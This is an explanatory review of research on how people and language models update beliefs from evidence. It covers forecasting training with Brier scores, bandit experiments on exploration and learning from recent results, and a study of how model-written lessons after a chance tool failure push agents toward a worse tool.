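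The pattern remained when Massey and Wu built series in which the right answer was about the same in every condition, and 29 of 32 participants leaned the way the researchers had predicted. Massey and Wu designed the series this way because someone who should answer 95% has more room to err downwards than upwards, so careless answers alone could look like underreaction.

The export agent works in conditions where people would probably overreact, since its tool rarely breaks and often fails by chance. With a tool that almost never fails unless it is broken, the more likely mistake would be to keep trying it. Massey and Wu mention the bicycle maker Schwinn, which dismissed the mountain bike as a fad and lost its lead in the American market, and Xerox, which moved resources to a new way of making chips that did not catch on. Such stories are weak evidence, because people choose them knowing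 how they ended, but they show that underreaction can do as much harm as overreaction.

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) found a similar pattern without the possibility of change in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*. They showed 500 people one card from either a green or a purple deck, each equally likely. One deck held more diamonds and the other more spades. If 51% of the purple deck and 49% of the green deck are diamonds, a diamond should raise the probability of purple from 50% to 51%.

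The strength of the evidence can be measured by its log odds, ln(ρ / (1 − ρ)), where ρ is the probability that the card points to the right deck. On this measure, people answered as if the weakest evidence were more than twice as strong as it was, and the strongest about two-thirds as strong. They switched from overreaction to underreaction at a ρ of about 64%. Older experiments mostly missed the overreaction because they rarely used evidence with a ρ below 60%.

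Doubling the strength of a 51% card gives 52%, which is only one point too high. The error matters when small pieces of evidence accumulate. If someone draws many such cards, putting each back, and sees 20 more diamonds than spades, the right answer is 69%, but a person who doubled the strength of every card would say 83%. With strong evidence, the error goes the other way, and a card that should justify an answer of 95% would lead to one of only about 88%.

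Augenblick and colleagues explain this by supposing that people can tell which way evidence points but have only a rough idea of how strong it is. People therefore assume its strength is moderate, so they overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence.

The pattern also appeared outside card games. In an experiment, 500 basketball fans changed their estimates of who would win too much after a basket early in the game and too little after one near the end. Augenblick and colleagues also examined about 260,000 sporting events on a betting market and about 20 years of prices for options on the American stock market. Nobody knows the right probabilities in those markets, so they relied on a property of any sound series of forecasts. The sum of its squared changes equals, on average, the fall in uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p), where p is the forecast probability.

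A forecast that starts at 50% and ends at certainty goes from an uncertainty of 0.25 to zero, so the squares of its changes should add up to 0.25 on average. If it goes straight from 50% to 100%, the total is exactly 0.25. If it goes to 70%, back to 50% and then to 100%, the total is 0.33. One such detour proves nothing, but an average well above 0.25 across many questions means the forecaster keeps reacting to news that turns out not to matter. In both markets, prices moved too much when the result was far off, and this excess shrank or reversed as the result came closer.

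Atanasov and colleagues applied this test to the Good Judgment Project and found that forecasts moved too much on average. Only people who made small changes moved by about the right amount. Their simulation had instead pointed to slight underreaction. Both results can hold because the simulation scored only the last forecast on each question, while the movement test counts every change. A forecaster can therefore make changes that are too large along the way and still finish with a forecast that is too cautious.

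How people react to evidence also depends on the question they are asked. Fan, Liang and Peng (2022), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, gave people the same information and asked either what the underlying state was or what would happen next. People underreacted when they inferred the state and overreacted when they forecast the outcome. This matches the difference between Massey and Wu's two tasks. If language models behave similarly, an agent may update its beliefs too little when it asks itself "is this tool broken?" and too much when it asks "will this tool fail tomorrow?"

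### Language models trained on resolved questions

A language model can practise on far more questions than a person can answer in a season. The questions have to resolve after the model's training data ends, or the model may have memorised the answers.

In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger had two fairly small models, each with 14 billion parameters, write pairs of different arguments and forecasts for roughly 10,000 questions from a prediction market. They ranked each pair by which forecast came closer to the result, and trained the models to prefer the closer one. On a separate set of questions, the trained models were 7 to 10% more accurate than the originals. They also beat copies trained on randomised rankings, so the improvement came from the outcomes and not just from extra training.

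In the example with a 70% event, 30% of such rankings would place the 60% forecast above the correct one. Thousands of questions can average out this noise, but they cannot fix a second problem with ranking by closeness. A forecast of 90% is closer to the result than a forecast of 70% whenever the event happens, so it ranks higher in seven comparisons out of ten, even though its expected Brier score is worse (0.25 against 0.21). This signal therefore favours overconfidence when the model cannot predict which events will happen.

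Using the Brier score itself as the reward avoids this, because a confident miss loses more than a confident hit gains. Turtel and colleagues took this approach later in 2025, in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. They used reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward answers more likely, to train a 14-billion-parameter model on about 110,000 questions, around 100,000 of them synthetic. When they combined seven of the model's forecasts for each question, it matched the accuracy of OpenAI's o1, then a leading model, with a Brier score of 0.193. It was also better calibrated than o1, meaning that events it rated 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time. Combining forecasts probably helped for the same reason that averaging a crowd's forecasts does.

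*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, by Chandak, Goel and colleagues, reports similar gains for a model with 8 billion parameters. They generated its training questions automatically from news stories, and found that both accuracy and calibration improved when they tested it on events from May to August 2025.

These models learned from thousands of results at a time. A forecasting agent that writes a post-mortem after each question learns from one, which is much weaker evidence. Suppose it gives an event a 70% chance, the event does not happen, and it notes that it should be less confident about such events. If 70% was right, moving to 60% worsens its expected Brier score by 0.01 per question, which is too little to notice in the next few scores. The Good Judgment Project's training also recommended post-mortems, but it had forecasters review successes as well as mistakes,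 and use base rates.

The agent would learn more from a table of its past forecasts and their results. If the events it rates at 70% really happen 60% of the time, the gap reaches twice its standard error after about 96 such events. Comparing the Brier scores of forecasts of 70% and 60% for the same events would take four times as many. Before the questions resolve, the agent can also compare the changes in its forecasts with those of a large group of human forecasters who have seen the same news. This removes the luck of the outcome and gives feedback within days, but an agent that learns only from the crowd will also learn the crowd's mistakes.

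## Language models choosing repeatedly from feedback

A model can learn from results without any change to its weights, because it reads the earlier results in a conversation before making its next choice. This learning is fairly easy to measure, since an experimenter can set the true odds and restart the conversation hundreds of times.

Most of these experiments use a bandit task, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A player repeatedly chooses between options with random payoffs and must learn the odds from the results. In the usual version, the player sees only the payoff of the option it chose, so each choice provides information as well as a payoff. Picking the option that looks best so far is called exploitation, and trying another to learn more about it is called exploration.

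### Following the last result

In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) showed the payoffs of both options after every choice, which removed the need to explore. They tested two inexpensive models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, on four tasks of 100 rounds each. They ran each task 40 separate times for each model and prompt format, and 110 people each played one task.

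The fourth task gives the clearest evidence. In each round, either option A paid 6 and B paid nothing, or B paid 9 and A paid nothing, with equal probability. Rounds were independent, so the best policy was to choose B every time, which averages 4.5. A player who always picks whichever option paid more in the last round chooses B half the time and averages 3.75. In an ordinary chat format, both models' choices matched this last-result rule 100% of the time. When each prompt also listed every earlier result, they still matched it 87 or 88% of the time. People matched it in 58% of rounds.

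These are the averages over all four tasks:

| Choices matching | Gemini, chat | Gemini, full list | GPT, chat | GPT, full list | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better result last round | 91% | 84% | 78% | 82% | 67% |
| Better average so far | 57% | 67% | 51% | 61% | 65% |

The averages are harder to interpret than the results of the fourth task. In the first task, one option always paid 0 and the other paid 1 in 90% of rounds but lost 10 in the rest. A player who ignored all results and always took the risky option would still match the last-result rule in about 90% of rounds. The choices after a loss of 10 are more informative, because they show that the models gave the loss too much weight in the next round and too little after that. The models mostly avoided the risky option in the next round, but nearly all of this reaction had disappeared one round later. Overall, they chose the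 risky option 74 to 90% of the time, although it loses 0.1 per round on average.

The export agent sees only the result of the tool it used, so the nearest equivalent is to keep a tool after a success and switch after a failure. If the tools succeed 88% and 60% of the time, an agent following this rule would use the better tool on about 77% of nights and succeed on about 82%. It would succeed on 88% of nights if it always used the better tool.

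### Good surprises and bad surprises

Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, tested whether good and bad results carry equal weight. They had Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model, visit four imaginary casinos 24 times each. Each casino had two slot machines that paid half a dollar or nothing, with a 25% or 75% chance of paying. They ran the experiment 50 times and fitted a standard formula from psychology to the choices:

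new V = V + α(r − V)

where V is the payoff expected from a machine, r is the payoff received, and α is the learning rate. At α = 1 only the latest result counts, and at α = 0 results have no effect. The best fit had a rate of 0.87 for results better than expected and 0.10 for results worse than expected.

If a win counts as 1, a loss as 0, and the expectation starts at 0.5, one win raises it to 0.935 while one loss lowers it only to 0.45. After that win, it takes six losses in a row to bring the expectation below 0.5.

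When the prompt reported both machines' payoffs, bad results from the machine Claude had not chosen counted for more than good ones, the reverse of the pattern for the chosen machine. In both cases, the results that favoured Claude's earlier choice had the most influence. The imbalance disappeared for plays that the prompt attributed to someone else. In that experiment, the learning rates for the model's own choices were 0.35 for good results and 0.08 for bad ones, while a single rate best fitted the other player's results. Writing an agent's log as if it were someone else's record might therefore reduce the imbalance, but Schubert and colleagues did not test whether this improves decisions.

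Unequal learning rates are not necessarily a mistake. Schubert and colleagues also trained small networks only to maximize their earnings in these tasks. The networks developed the same imbalances and earned more than either Claude or people. It is unclear whether language models keep the imbalance in tasks where it lowers their earnings. The learning rates are also inferred from choices, and a different process could have produced the same choices.

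More recent models tended to stick with one option in a similar test. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek choose between two planets for 100 rounds, with 200 runs in each condition. When both planets gave rewards in 25% of rounds, DeepSeek and Gemini switched after only 3% of losses at the least random setting, and GPT-4.1 after 9%. In at least 90% of runs, the model chose the same planet in 80 or more of the 100 rounds. The models almost always began with the planet named first, and an early win there made them more likely to stay.

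This stubbornness didn't reduce the models' expected rewards, because the planets were equally good. It also made little difference when one planet gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%. GPT-4.1 and Gemini earned about 73 and 74, against an expected 75 for always choosing the better planet. But the better planet was also the one the models tended to try first, so the test shows little about how they would recover from a bad start.

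Some models follow the last result while others ignore nearly every loss, and these findings are hard to reconcile. The difference may be partly due to feedback. Horowitz and Plonsky showed models both payoffs, so the models could see when the other option would have paid. A loss on one planet doesn't show that about the other planet. Feedback can't explain the whole difference, because Claude v1.3 also saw both payoffs in one experiment and still favoured its earlier choices. The models and prompts differed too. The evidence does not support a general claim that language models overreact to their latest result.

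### The hot stove effect

A learner that sees only the results of its own choices can also make a lasting error without misjudging any evidence. It stops choosing a good option that starts badly and never sees the results that would correct its impression, whereas it keeps choosing a poor option that starts well and soon learns that the option is poor. Denrell and March described this in 2001 as the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too.

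Suppose a risky option pays 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, while a safe option always pays 0.5. A learner starts with the risky option and switches permanently to the safe one if the risky option's average payoff so far falls below 0.5. How likely is the learner to switch, even though the risky option pays more on average?

The average is below 0.5 exactly when losses outnumber wins. Wins minus losses is a random walk that starts at 0 and goes up by 1 with probability 0.6 or down by 1 with probability 0.4. The learner leaves when this difference first reaches −1. We write x for the probability that this ever happens.

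With probability 0.4, the first try is a loss and the learner leaves at once. With probability 0.6, it is a win, and the count stands at 1. To reach −1 it must then fall by one step twice, first to 0 and then to −1. Each of these falls has probability x, because the odds of the walk are the same wherever it stands. So

x = 0.4 + 0.6x²

This equation has two solutions, x = 1 and x = 2/3, and the second is the one that applies. To see why, let xₙ be the probability of leaving within n tries. Then x₀ = 0, and by the same reasoning as before, xₙ₊₁ is at most 0.4 + 0.6xₙ². If xₙ is no more than 2/3, then xₙ₊₁ is no more than 0.4 + 0.6 × 4/9, which equals 2/3. The probability therefore never rises above 2/3, which rules out x = 1.

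Two out of three learners end up with the worse option. Most of them abandon the better option early. Of all learners, 40% abandon it after the first try and 54% within five tries. The average long-run payoff across all learners is 0.53 per round, compared with 0.6 for the better option.

Suppose the risky option gives a reward only 40% of the time, so the safe one is better. The equation becomes x = 0.6 + 0.4x², with solutions 1 and 1.5. A probability can't exceed 1, so x = 1 and the learner is certain to leave eventually, even after a lucky start. Leaving takes five tries on average. The learner loses an average of 0.5 in total by trying the poor option, but loses 0.1 in every later round after leaving the good one.

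Waiting longer before judging reduces the error. If the learner must try the risky option m times before it may leave, the chance of ever abandoning the better option is

P(fewer wins than losses in m tries) + 2/3 × P(no more wins than losses in m tries)

| Tries before the learner may leave | Chance of abandoning the better option |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 10 | 41% |
| 30 | 21% |
| 100 | 3.5% |

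Each extra try of the risky option loses 0.1 when that option is really the worse one. The extra tries are still worthwhile if the learner expects to face the choice many more times.

*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) cites evidence of the effect in people's risk taking, in their underestimation of how trustworthy others are, and in company executives' decisions. The effect also occurs in online reviews. Consumers avoid products with poor reviews, so few people buy them and correct an undeserved bad rating, which therefore lasts longer than an undeserved good one. The paper also proves that the bias arises even if a bad impression only reduces how often an option is tried.

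The export agent is well protected because its log already holds 300 runs of each tool. A newly installed tool that fails on its first night is much more exposed. The effect also disappears if the agent sees results for options it did not choose, as in Horowitz and Plonsky's tasks.

### Models that stop exploring

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on a harder bandit task in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024). One of five buttons gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. With few runs, total reward over 100 rounds is too noisy to compare methods, so they counted the runs in which a model never pressed the best button in the second half. More rounds would not help such a run, because a model can't learn that a button is good if it never presses it.

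For comparison, they ran a simple program that tries each button once and then always presses the one with the best average so far. It failed in this way in 48% of 1,000 runs, much as the hot stove effect would predict. Two standard methods that deliberately explore failed in 1 to 2% of runs. GPT-4 did about as badly as the simple program. It failed in over 60% of 20 longer runs, each lasting 500 rounds, when given only a list of its past results.

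They then tried changing the prompt. The most useful combination gave GPT-4 the number of presses and average payoff for each button, a hint to balance exploring and exploiting, and a request to reason step by step.

| What GPT-4 received | Failed runs out of 10 |
|---|---|
| List of past results only | 5 |
| Counts and averages instead of the list | 6 |
| List and a hint to explore | 7 |
| List and a request to reason | 5 |
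| Counts, hint and request to reason | 3 |
| Counts, hint and a repeated request to reason | 0 |

Ten runs are too few to rank the first four prompts. In a follow-up with 40 runs of 200 rounds, the full combination failed about once, compared with about five times when GPT-4 was given the plain list instead of the counts. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that the summary is important, but the gap is about 1.7 times its standard error, so it could be luck.

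Making choices more random was less useful. When they had GPT-4 state a probability for each button and drew its choice from those probabilities, it kept pressing all five about equally often. It no longer neglected the best button, but it never came to favor it, and it earned less than the standard methods. In Wang and colleagues' test with one clearly better planet, raising the randomness settings to their maximum cut Gemini's earnings from 74 to 50. At those settings, Gemini chose the better planet only 65% of the time and only about 2% of its answers were invalid, though Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the invalid answers.

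Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, studied why models stop exploring by giving three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model 50 rounds of choosing among 10 buttons. Even when reasoning step by step, the smallest model tried only 40% of the buttons and the larger two tried 65%. Hardly any model tried a new button after the tenth round. With 20 buttons, the largest models left 55% untried.

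The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, also tended to repeat whichever action appeared most often in its history, even if that action had earned low rewards. The 27-billion-parameter version mostly avoided this, but still favoured the best of the actions it had already tried.

This happens even when a model has worked out which option it should choose. The researchers asked the largest model to use a standard method called UCB, which scores each option by its average payoff plus a bonus that is larger for options tried fewer times. The model correctly identified the highest-scoring option 87% of the time. In those cases, it chose that option only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it chose the highest-scoring option among those it had already tried.

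### Forcing or training exploration

The simplest remedy that Schmied and colleagues tested was also the most effective. They made the model try every button once before choosing freely, and the largest model then came close to UCB's performance. This suggests that the model could use evidence once it had some. The remedy works only when there are few options, though, and an agent can't try every possible way of writing a program.

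They also trained the models on bandit tasks with reinforcement learning. After 30,000 updates, the share of buttons the smallest model tried rose by 12 percentage points and it earned more, but it still explored too little. Adding a reward of 1 for each new button it tried raised that share from 50% to 70%. Training it to imitate 32,000 games played by UCB brought its results about level with UCB's. These are large improvements on the training task, but they don't show that a model will explore sensibly when its options are software tools or research ideas.

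*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2026) tests training on richer tasks. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards each attempt separately, so a first attempt that fails but reveals something useful earns nothing. This method gives the model up to three attempts at the same problem, with a written reflection after each failure, and gives the earlier attempts part of the credit for later success. A model with 4 billion parameters then had these success rates, compared with the best ordinary training method:

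| Task | Ordinary training, first attempt | Ordinary training, within three | New method, first attempt | New method, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minesweeper | 52.0% | 55.1% | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| Simulated online shopping | 73.4% | 75.2% | 67.8% | 89.1% |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | 41.6% | 44.1% | 42.4% | 55.9% |

Both methods used the same number of practice attempts per update. On two of the tasks, the new method did worse than ordinary training at first but much better by the third attempt. This is what one would expect if the model gave up some early success to gain information. On those two tasks, ordinary training would be better for an agent that gets only one attempt at each problem.

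### What has changed in newer models

Many current models can write out long reasoning before they answer, which most of the models above could not do or were not allowed to do. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps. In its game, one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. A player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the button that favours red. Some buttons may be unavailable during these rounds. The presses earn nothing, so the game separates gathering evidence from using it.

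A player using the best possible strategy names the right button in 67.8% of games. Guiomar and colleagues split a player's shortfall from that rate into two parts. They calculated how often the player would have been right if it had drawn the best conclusion from the evidence it gathered. The gap between this rate and 67.8% is the loss from poor evidence, and the rest of the shortfall is the loss from poor use of the evidence.

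For the eight models tested at both low and high reasoning effort, more reasoning cut the loss from misusing evidence by 10.9 percentage points, but the loss from gathering the wrong evidence by only 3.0. At high effort, the models lost an average of 2.9 points by misusing evidence and 5.1 by gathering the wrong evidence. The 46 people who completed the experiment showed the opposite pattern, losing 5.8 points by misusing evidence and 1.5 by gathering the wrong evidence. People were right in about 61% of games overall, roughly the same as the best model.

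The same experiment helps explain the conflicting results about recent outcomes. Guiomar and colleagues estimated how much weight each model gave to early and late evidence. Weak performers often relied too much on one or the other, while the best gave nearly equal weight to both. More reasoning usually moved a model towards equal weights, so it may reduce both errors.

*Explore or Confirm?* (2026) finds a similar weakness in how models gather evidence. In its task, a model chooses what to measure, receives noisy measurements, and then makes a final selection. GPT-6.1 Sol, released in September 2026, lost 0.93 points through exploration and 0.16 through its final selection. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 0.70 and 0.38, and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 1.04 and 0.02. The totals are almost identical, so the newer models did no better overall on this task. But their reasoning was off or at its lowest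 setting, and the prompt didn't mention measurement error or the option of repeating a measurement. More reasoning or a better prompt might well have changed the result.

A good record of past results seems to prevent most overreaction to a single failure. Nakayashiki's eleven models from 2026 received each tool's success counts. After the better tool failed, they chose the worse one only 0.4% of the time if the accompanying memory note was irrelevant. A written lesson about the failure made them choose the worse tool much more often.

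Bandit tasks with anonymous buttons may also make models look better than they are, because real options have names. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) shows that the connotations of these names bias exploration. A tool called "fast_export" might therefore get more tries than its results justify.

### When one failure should change the choice

All of these bandit tasks have fixed odds, so they reward patience. Other experiments change the rules without warning. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) describes one in which accuracy drops to nearly zero on the first trial after the context switches. When the task's structure let players infer the switch, one wrong answer was enough for language models to recover to about 80% accuracy on the next trial, and for people to recover to over 90%. Reacting strongly to one failure was correct here because that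 failure was almost impossible under the old rule.

Models don't always adapt so well. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), all the models except DeepSeek outperformed people in an experiment with changing rules. But their mistakes came more often from sticking with the old rule than from random error, while the reverse was true of people. *Can foundation models actively gather information in interactive environments to test hypotheses?* (2024) tests models with an unannounced change halfway through 20 trials. Even Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7, which explored well before the change, struggled to adapt unless the prompt provided aids such as summaries.

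A summary that gives only lifetime counts can hide a change. An agent is probably more likely to notice that a tool has broken if it also sees its latest results separately, in order and with their error messages.

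## Lessons written after a chance failure

An agent that can see two tools' success counts almost always stays with the better tool after a single failure. Nakayashiki tested whether it still does after reading a model-written lesson about the failure. Each comparison keeps the decision and the log the same, and only chance determines whether the lesson comes from a success or a failure.

### How the experiment worked

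The 256 scenarios are invented but ordinary jobs, such as sending invoices, running backups or rebuilding a search index. In each, an agent can use either of two tools that differ only in how often they have worked. Even if the better tool failed once more and the other succeeded once more, the better tool's estimated success rate would still be at least ten percentage points higher.

Nakayashiki scripted four previous runs for each scenario, one for each combination of the agent's choice (the better or worse tool) and the call's result (success or a temporary error). A model read one of these runs and wrote lessons from it. A new session of the same model then prepared the next scheduled run. It saw the log, the result of the previous run and one memory item, and named the tool it would call first.

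The memory item can be the lesson from the run just described to the reader, the lesson from the same decision with the opposite result, a true but irrelevant fact about the job, or a bare order to use the worse tool. None of these adds an observation about the tools, so a reader told where the lesson came from could ignore it without losing information. But the reader was told only that its memory came from earlier runs, so it might have treated the lesson as based on experience missing from the log.

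Because pilot runs had shaped the design, Nakayashiki published the scenarios, prompts and analysis code before collecting any answers for the final analysis, and recorded a cryptographic hash of the files on the Bitcoin blockchain. Eleven models from eight companies then gave 90,084 usable answers in October 2026.

### One instruction for success, another for failure

The lesson writers used the two instructions that Ouyang and colleagues wrote for ReasoningBank, one for successes and one for failures. The failure instruction is to explain what caused the failure and how to prevent it, with no mention that the agent may have done nothing wrong.

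ReasoningBank's public code differs slightly from the paper, which asks for insights that apply to other tasks. The code's failure instruction tells the model to prefer "concrete, actionable recovery procedures" to abstract principles. Nakayashiki used the code's wording, but replaced its reference to web navigation and allowed the model to name the tools.

Other researchers have adopted this design. *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) reprints a version of the failure instruction for household tasks, including the preference for recovery procedures. In *Routed Continual Learning* (2026), as in the original, the model's judgment of its own attempt determines which instruction it gets, so a model that misjudges its attempt gets the wrong instruction.

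The evidence for learning from failures in this way is positive but limited. Ouyang and colleagues found that adding lessons from failures improved results on shopping tasks, but the gain amounts to six tasks out of 187. When failures were added to two rival memory systems designed to learn only from successes, one gained a point and the other lost two. *RRM* (2026), which describes another memory system, treats lessons from failures as less reliable because a failed run yields only a hypothesis about what went wrong, whereas a correct result validates the strategy. The caution about failures is sensible, but a correct result does not validate the strategy if it came from luck.

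### What the lesson added

Nakayashiki's main measure, called P2, concerns runs in which the agent chose the better tool. If Y is the share of readers that name the worse tool for the next run, then

P2 = (Y[failure, lesson] − Y[success, lesson]) − (Y[failure, irrelevant note] − Y[success, irrelevant note])

The first bracket is the effect of the previous result on readers that also have the lesson written from it. The second is its effect on readers with an irrelevant note. Subtracting the second removes any reaction to the bare result, so P2 is zero if the lessons add nothing to the influence of luck. Averaged over the eleven models, it was

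(0.116 − 0.001) − (0.004 − 0.001) = 0.112

with a 95% interval from 0.097 to 0.126. After a chance failure of the better tool, readers with the lesson named the worse tool in 11.6% of next runs, compared with 0.4% of readers with an irrelevant note.

The effect appeared only when readers both heard of the failure and got the lesson written from it. When they heard of the failure but got the lesson written from a success, they named the worse tool 0.4% of the time. When they got the failure lesson but heard that the better tool had succeeded, the rate was 0.2%. The experiment can't show whether the advice itself persuaded the readers or whether a second mention of the failure would have been enough. Nakayashiki suggests testing this with a memory item that records the failure without giving advice.

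Lucky successes had almost no effect. After the worse tool succeeded by chance, readers with the lesson named that tool in 0.4% of next runs, compared with 0.3% for readers with an irrelevant note. The measure corresponding to P2 was 0.002, with an interval from −0.001 to 0.005.

One possible reason is that the log contradicted any praise of the worse tool. An agent without a log would lack that protection. The instructions may also matter, since only after a failure is the agent asked for a way to prevent what happened. The scripts also differed, because the agent explained its good decision by calling the tool more reliable but gave no reason for its bad one.

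If failures are independent and the tools work 88% and 60% of the time, a P2 of 0.112 lowers the success rate of the next run by about 3 percentage points. The better tool fails only about one night in eight, so the loss averaged over all nights is about 0.4 points. That average is small, but it counts only one later choice. Each reader saw one lesson once and named a tool without running it, so the experiment can't show what happens when a lesson stays in memory for months or many lessons accumulate.

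### Differences between models

The average hides large differences. These are the results after a chance failure of the better tool:

| Model | Worse tool named, irrelevant note | Worse tool named, failure lesson | P2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.000 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.000 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.0% | 3.1% | 0.031 |
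| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.0% | 5.1% | 0.047 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.0% | 10.5% | 0.105 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 12.5% | 0.125 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 12.5% | 0.125 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 0.0% | 16.9% | 0.166 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0% | 27.7% | 0.277 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4.3% | 39.1% | 0.352 |

The three models at the top never named the worse tool in any of the conditions that P2 compares. With 256 scenarios, their true rate could still be as high as about 1.4%. Under the rules fixed in advance, the effect counted as detected in the six models from Grok 4.7 down. Claude Haiku 5.5 fell short by a single answer, in which it named one tool but argued for the other.

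Each model read only lessons it had written. Qwen's result could therefore come from bad advice, from following advice too readily, or from both. Swapping lessons between Qwen and Claude Opus 5.5 would separate these explanations.

Searching the lessons for the worse tool's name would not have shown which models switched to it. The name appeared in 67% of Claude Opus 5.5's failure lessons, but that model never switched. Grok 4.7 switched in 10.5% of cases, although the name appeared in none of its lessons.

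A developer who checks only whether an agent resists suspicious commands in its memory would have cleared two models that were influenced by lessons they had written. Kimi K3 never named the worse tool in 1,024 answers after reading a bare order to use it, and Grok 4.7 named it only four times.

### A good lesson and a misleading one

Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a good lesson after a chance failure in a shipping task. The better tool had worked in 210 of 240 runs and the other in 145. "One failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)," the model wrote, and it recommended staying with the tool that had the better record. It added that the error, a missing confirmation, left the result unknown, so the agent should check whether the booking existed before anyone repeated it. That advice is useful even though the failure was due to chance.

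After a backup failed, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote a misleading lesson about what to do after an error: "Immediately try the alternate backup tool in the same run before calling finish". The better tool had worked in 309 of 365 runs and the other in 196, and according to the log, failures were independent.

This advice is sensible if a run allows a second attempt. With tools that work 88% and 60% of the time, trying the other tool after an error raises the chance of success from 88% to about 95%. But the model that read the advice applied it to the next day's first choice and chose the worse tool. It gave the recent failure and the stored advice as reasons, while also repeating that failures were independent. When given an irrelevant note instead, the same model compared the two success rates and chose the better tool.

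In one lesson, Grok 4.7 argued against using the log at all: "Historical success rate is a weak tie-break, not a health check." The log in that scenario also included a statement that failures were independent, so the success rate was the best guide available.

Nakayashiki selected the two misleading lessons because the reader had switched tools, so they don't show how common such lessons are. They do suggest that the writer may draw too broad a conclusion, or that the reader may ignore the condition attached to a sound one. A lesson that explicitly applied only to the run in which the error occurred would help tell these two problems apart.

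### When switching would be right

P2 was 0.042 in the 128 scenarios where the log included a statement that failures were independent, and 0.181 in the 128 where it didn't. The same program generated both sets, so the statement probably explains most of the difference, but Nakayashiki did not test the same scenario with and without it.

Where the log contained the statement, choosing the worse tool was a clear mistake. Where it did not, a reader might have suspected that the better tool had broken down. For the export agent, a 1% prior chance of a breakdown was too low to justify switching after one failure. If that chance is q, and a working tool fails 12% of the time, the probability that the tool is broken after one failure is

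b = q / (q + (1 − q) × 0.12)

and the chance that it works next time is 0.88 × (1 − b). The agent should switch if this is below the rival's 60%.

With a 2% prior chance of a breakdown,

b = 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.12) = 14.5%

and the tool still has a 75.2% chance of working, so the agent should stay. With a 10% prior chance,

b = 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.12) = 48.1%

and the chance of success falls to 45.7%, so the agent should switch. The two choices are equally good at a prior of about 5.3%.

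This assumes that nobody repairs the tool before the next run. If a broken tool had a 50% chance of being repaired overnight, the tool's chance of success after one failure would be 67% even with the 10% prior, and staying with it would again be right. Switching is therefore less justified for a daily scheduled job than for an agent choosing its next call a minute later.

The readers had little reason to assume a breakdown probability as high as 10%, because every prompt described both tools as "operational today" and the log as stable for months. Nakayashiki cautiously describes switches as deviations from the log, not errors, when the scenario lacked the independence statement. But if the readers' own suspicion of a breakdown had justified switching, readers given an irrelevant note should have switched too. They hardly ever did, and the lesson contained no further evidence of a breakdown.

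An agent could estimate the risk better from a log that lists results in order. Suppose the better tool failed 36 times in 300 runs. If failures are independent, about four of them should come directly before another failure. If 15 or more do, the tool worked less than 60% of the time right after a failure, and the agent should use the rival for the run that follows one.

Industry figures are of limited help in choosing q. *Assess and Summarize* (2023) examines more than 6,000 outages at Microsoft and reports that outages with persistent effects were 1.81 times as common as those with intermittent effects. But staff had already recorded these incidents as outages, and the calculation requires the chance that a tool has broken when nothing has yet been recorded.

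Other experiments suggest that the cause of an error matters more than a general habit of retrying or switching. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) examines what agents did right after their first failed tool call. The models that usually retried included the most accurate one and some much weaker ones, while those that usually switched had middling accuracy. A brief explanation of what was wrong with the tools turned most failed tasks into successes. A lesson that gives only the next tool to try leaves out the information that would help most.

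### Changing the writing instruction

Nakayashiki tested two changes to the instructions. The first was a three-sentence note added to both. Under this note, the model had to judge whether the decision was sound given what the agent knew beforehand, and could recommend acting differently only if it was unsound. The note also included a warning that a single outcome is not by itself evidence either way. With this decision-quality note, readers named the worse tool in 7.5% of runs after a chance failure, down from 11.6%.

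The second change replaced the two instructions with one for both outcomes. It also asked the model to say so if nothing about the task needed to change. The rate fell to 3.1%.

| Model | Original instructions | Decision-quality note | Single instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
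| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% |

The note met the rule fixed in advance for reducing harm with Grok 4.7, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but not with Qwen 3.8 Max, Mistral Large 4 or Kimi K3. The single instruction met the rule for every model in the table except Mistral Large 4. The instruction had the lower average rate, but the note worked better for Grok 4.7, and the plan did not include a direct comparison of the two changes.

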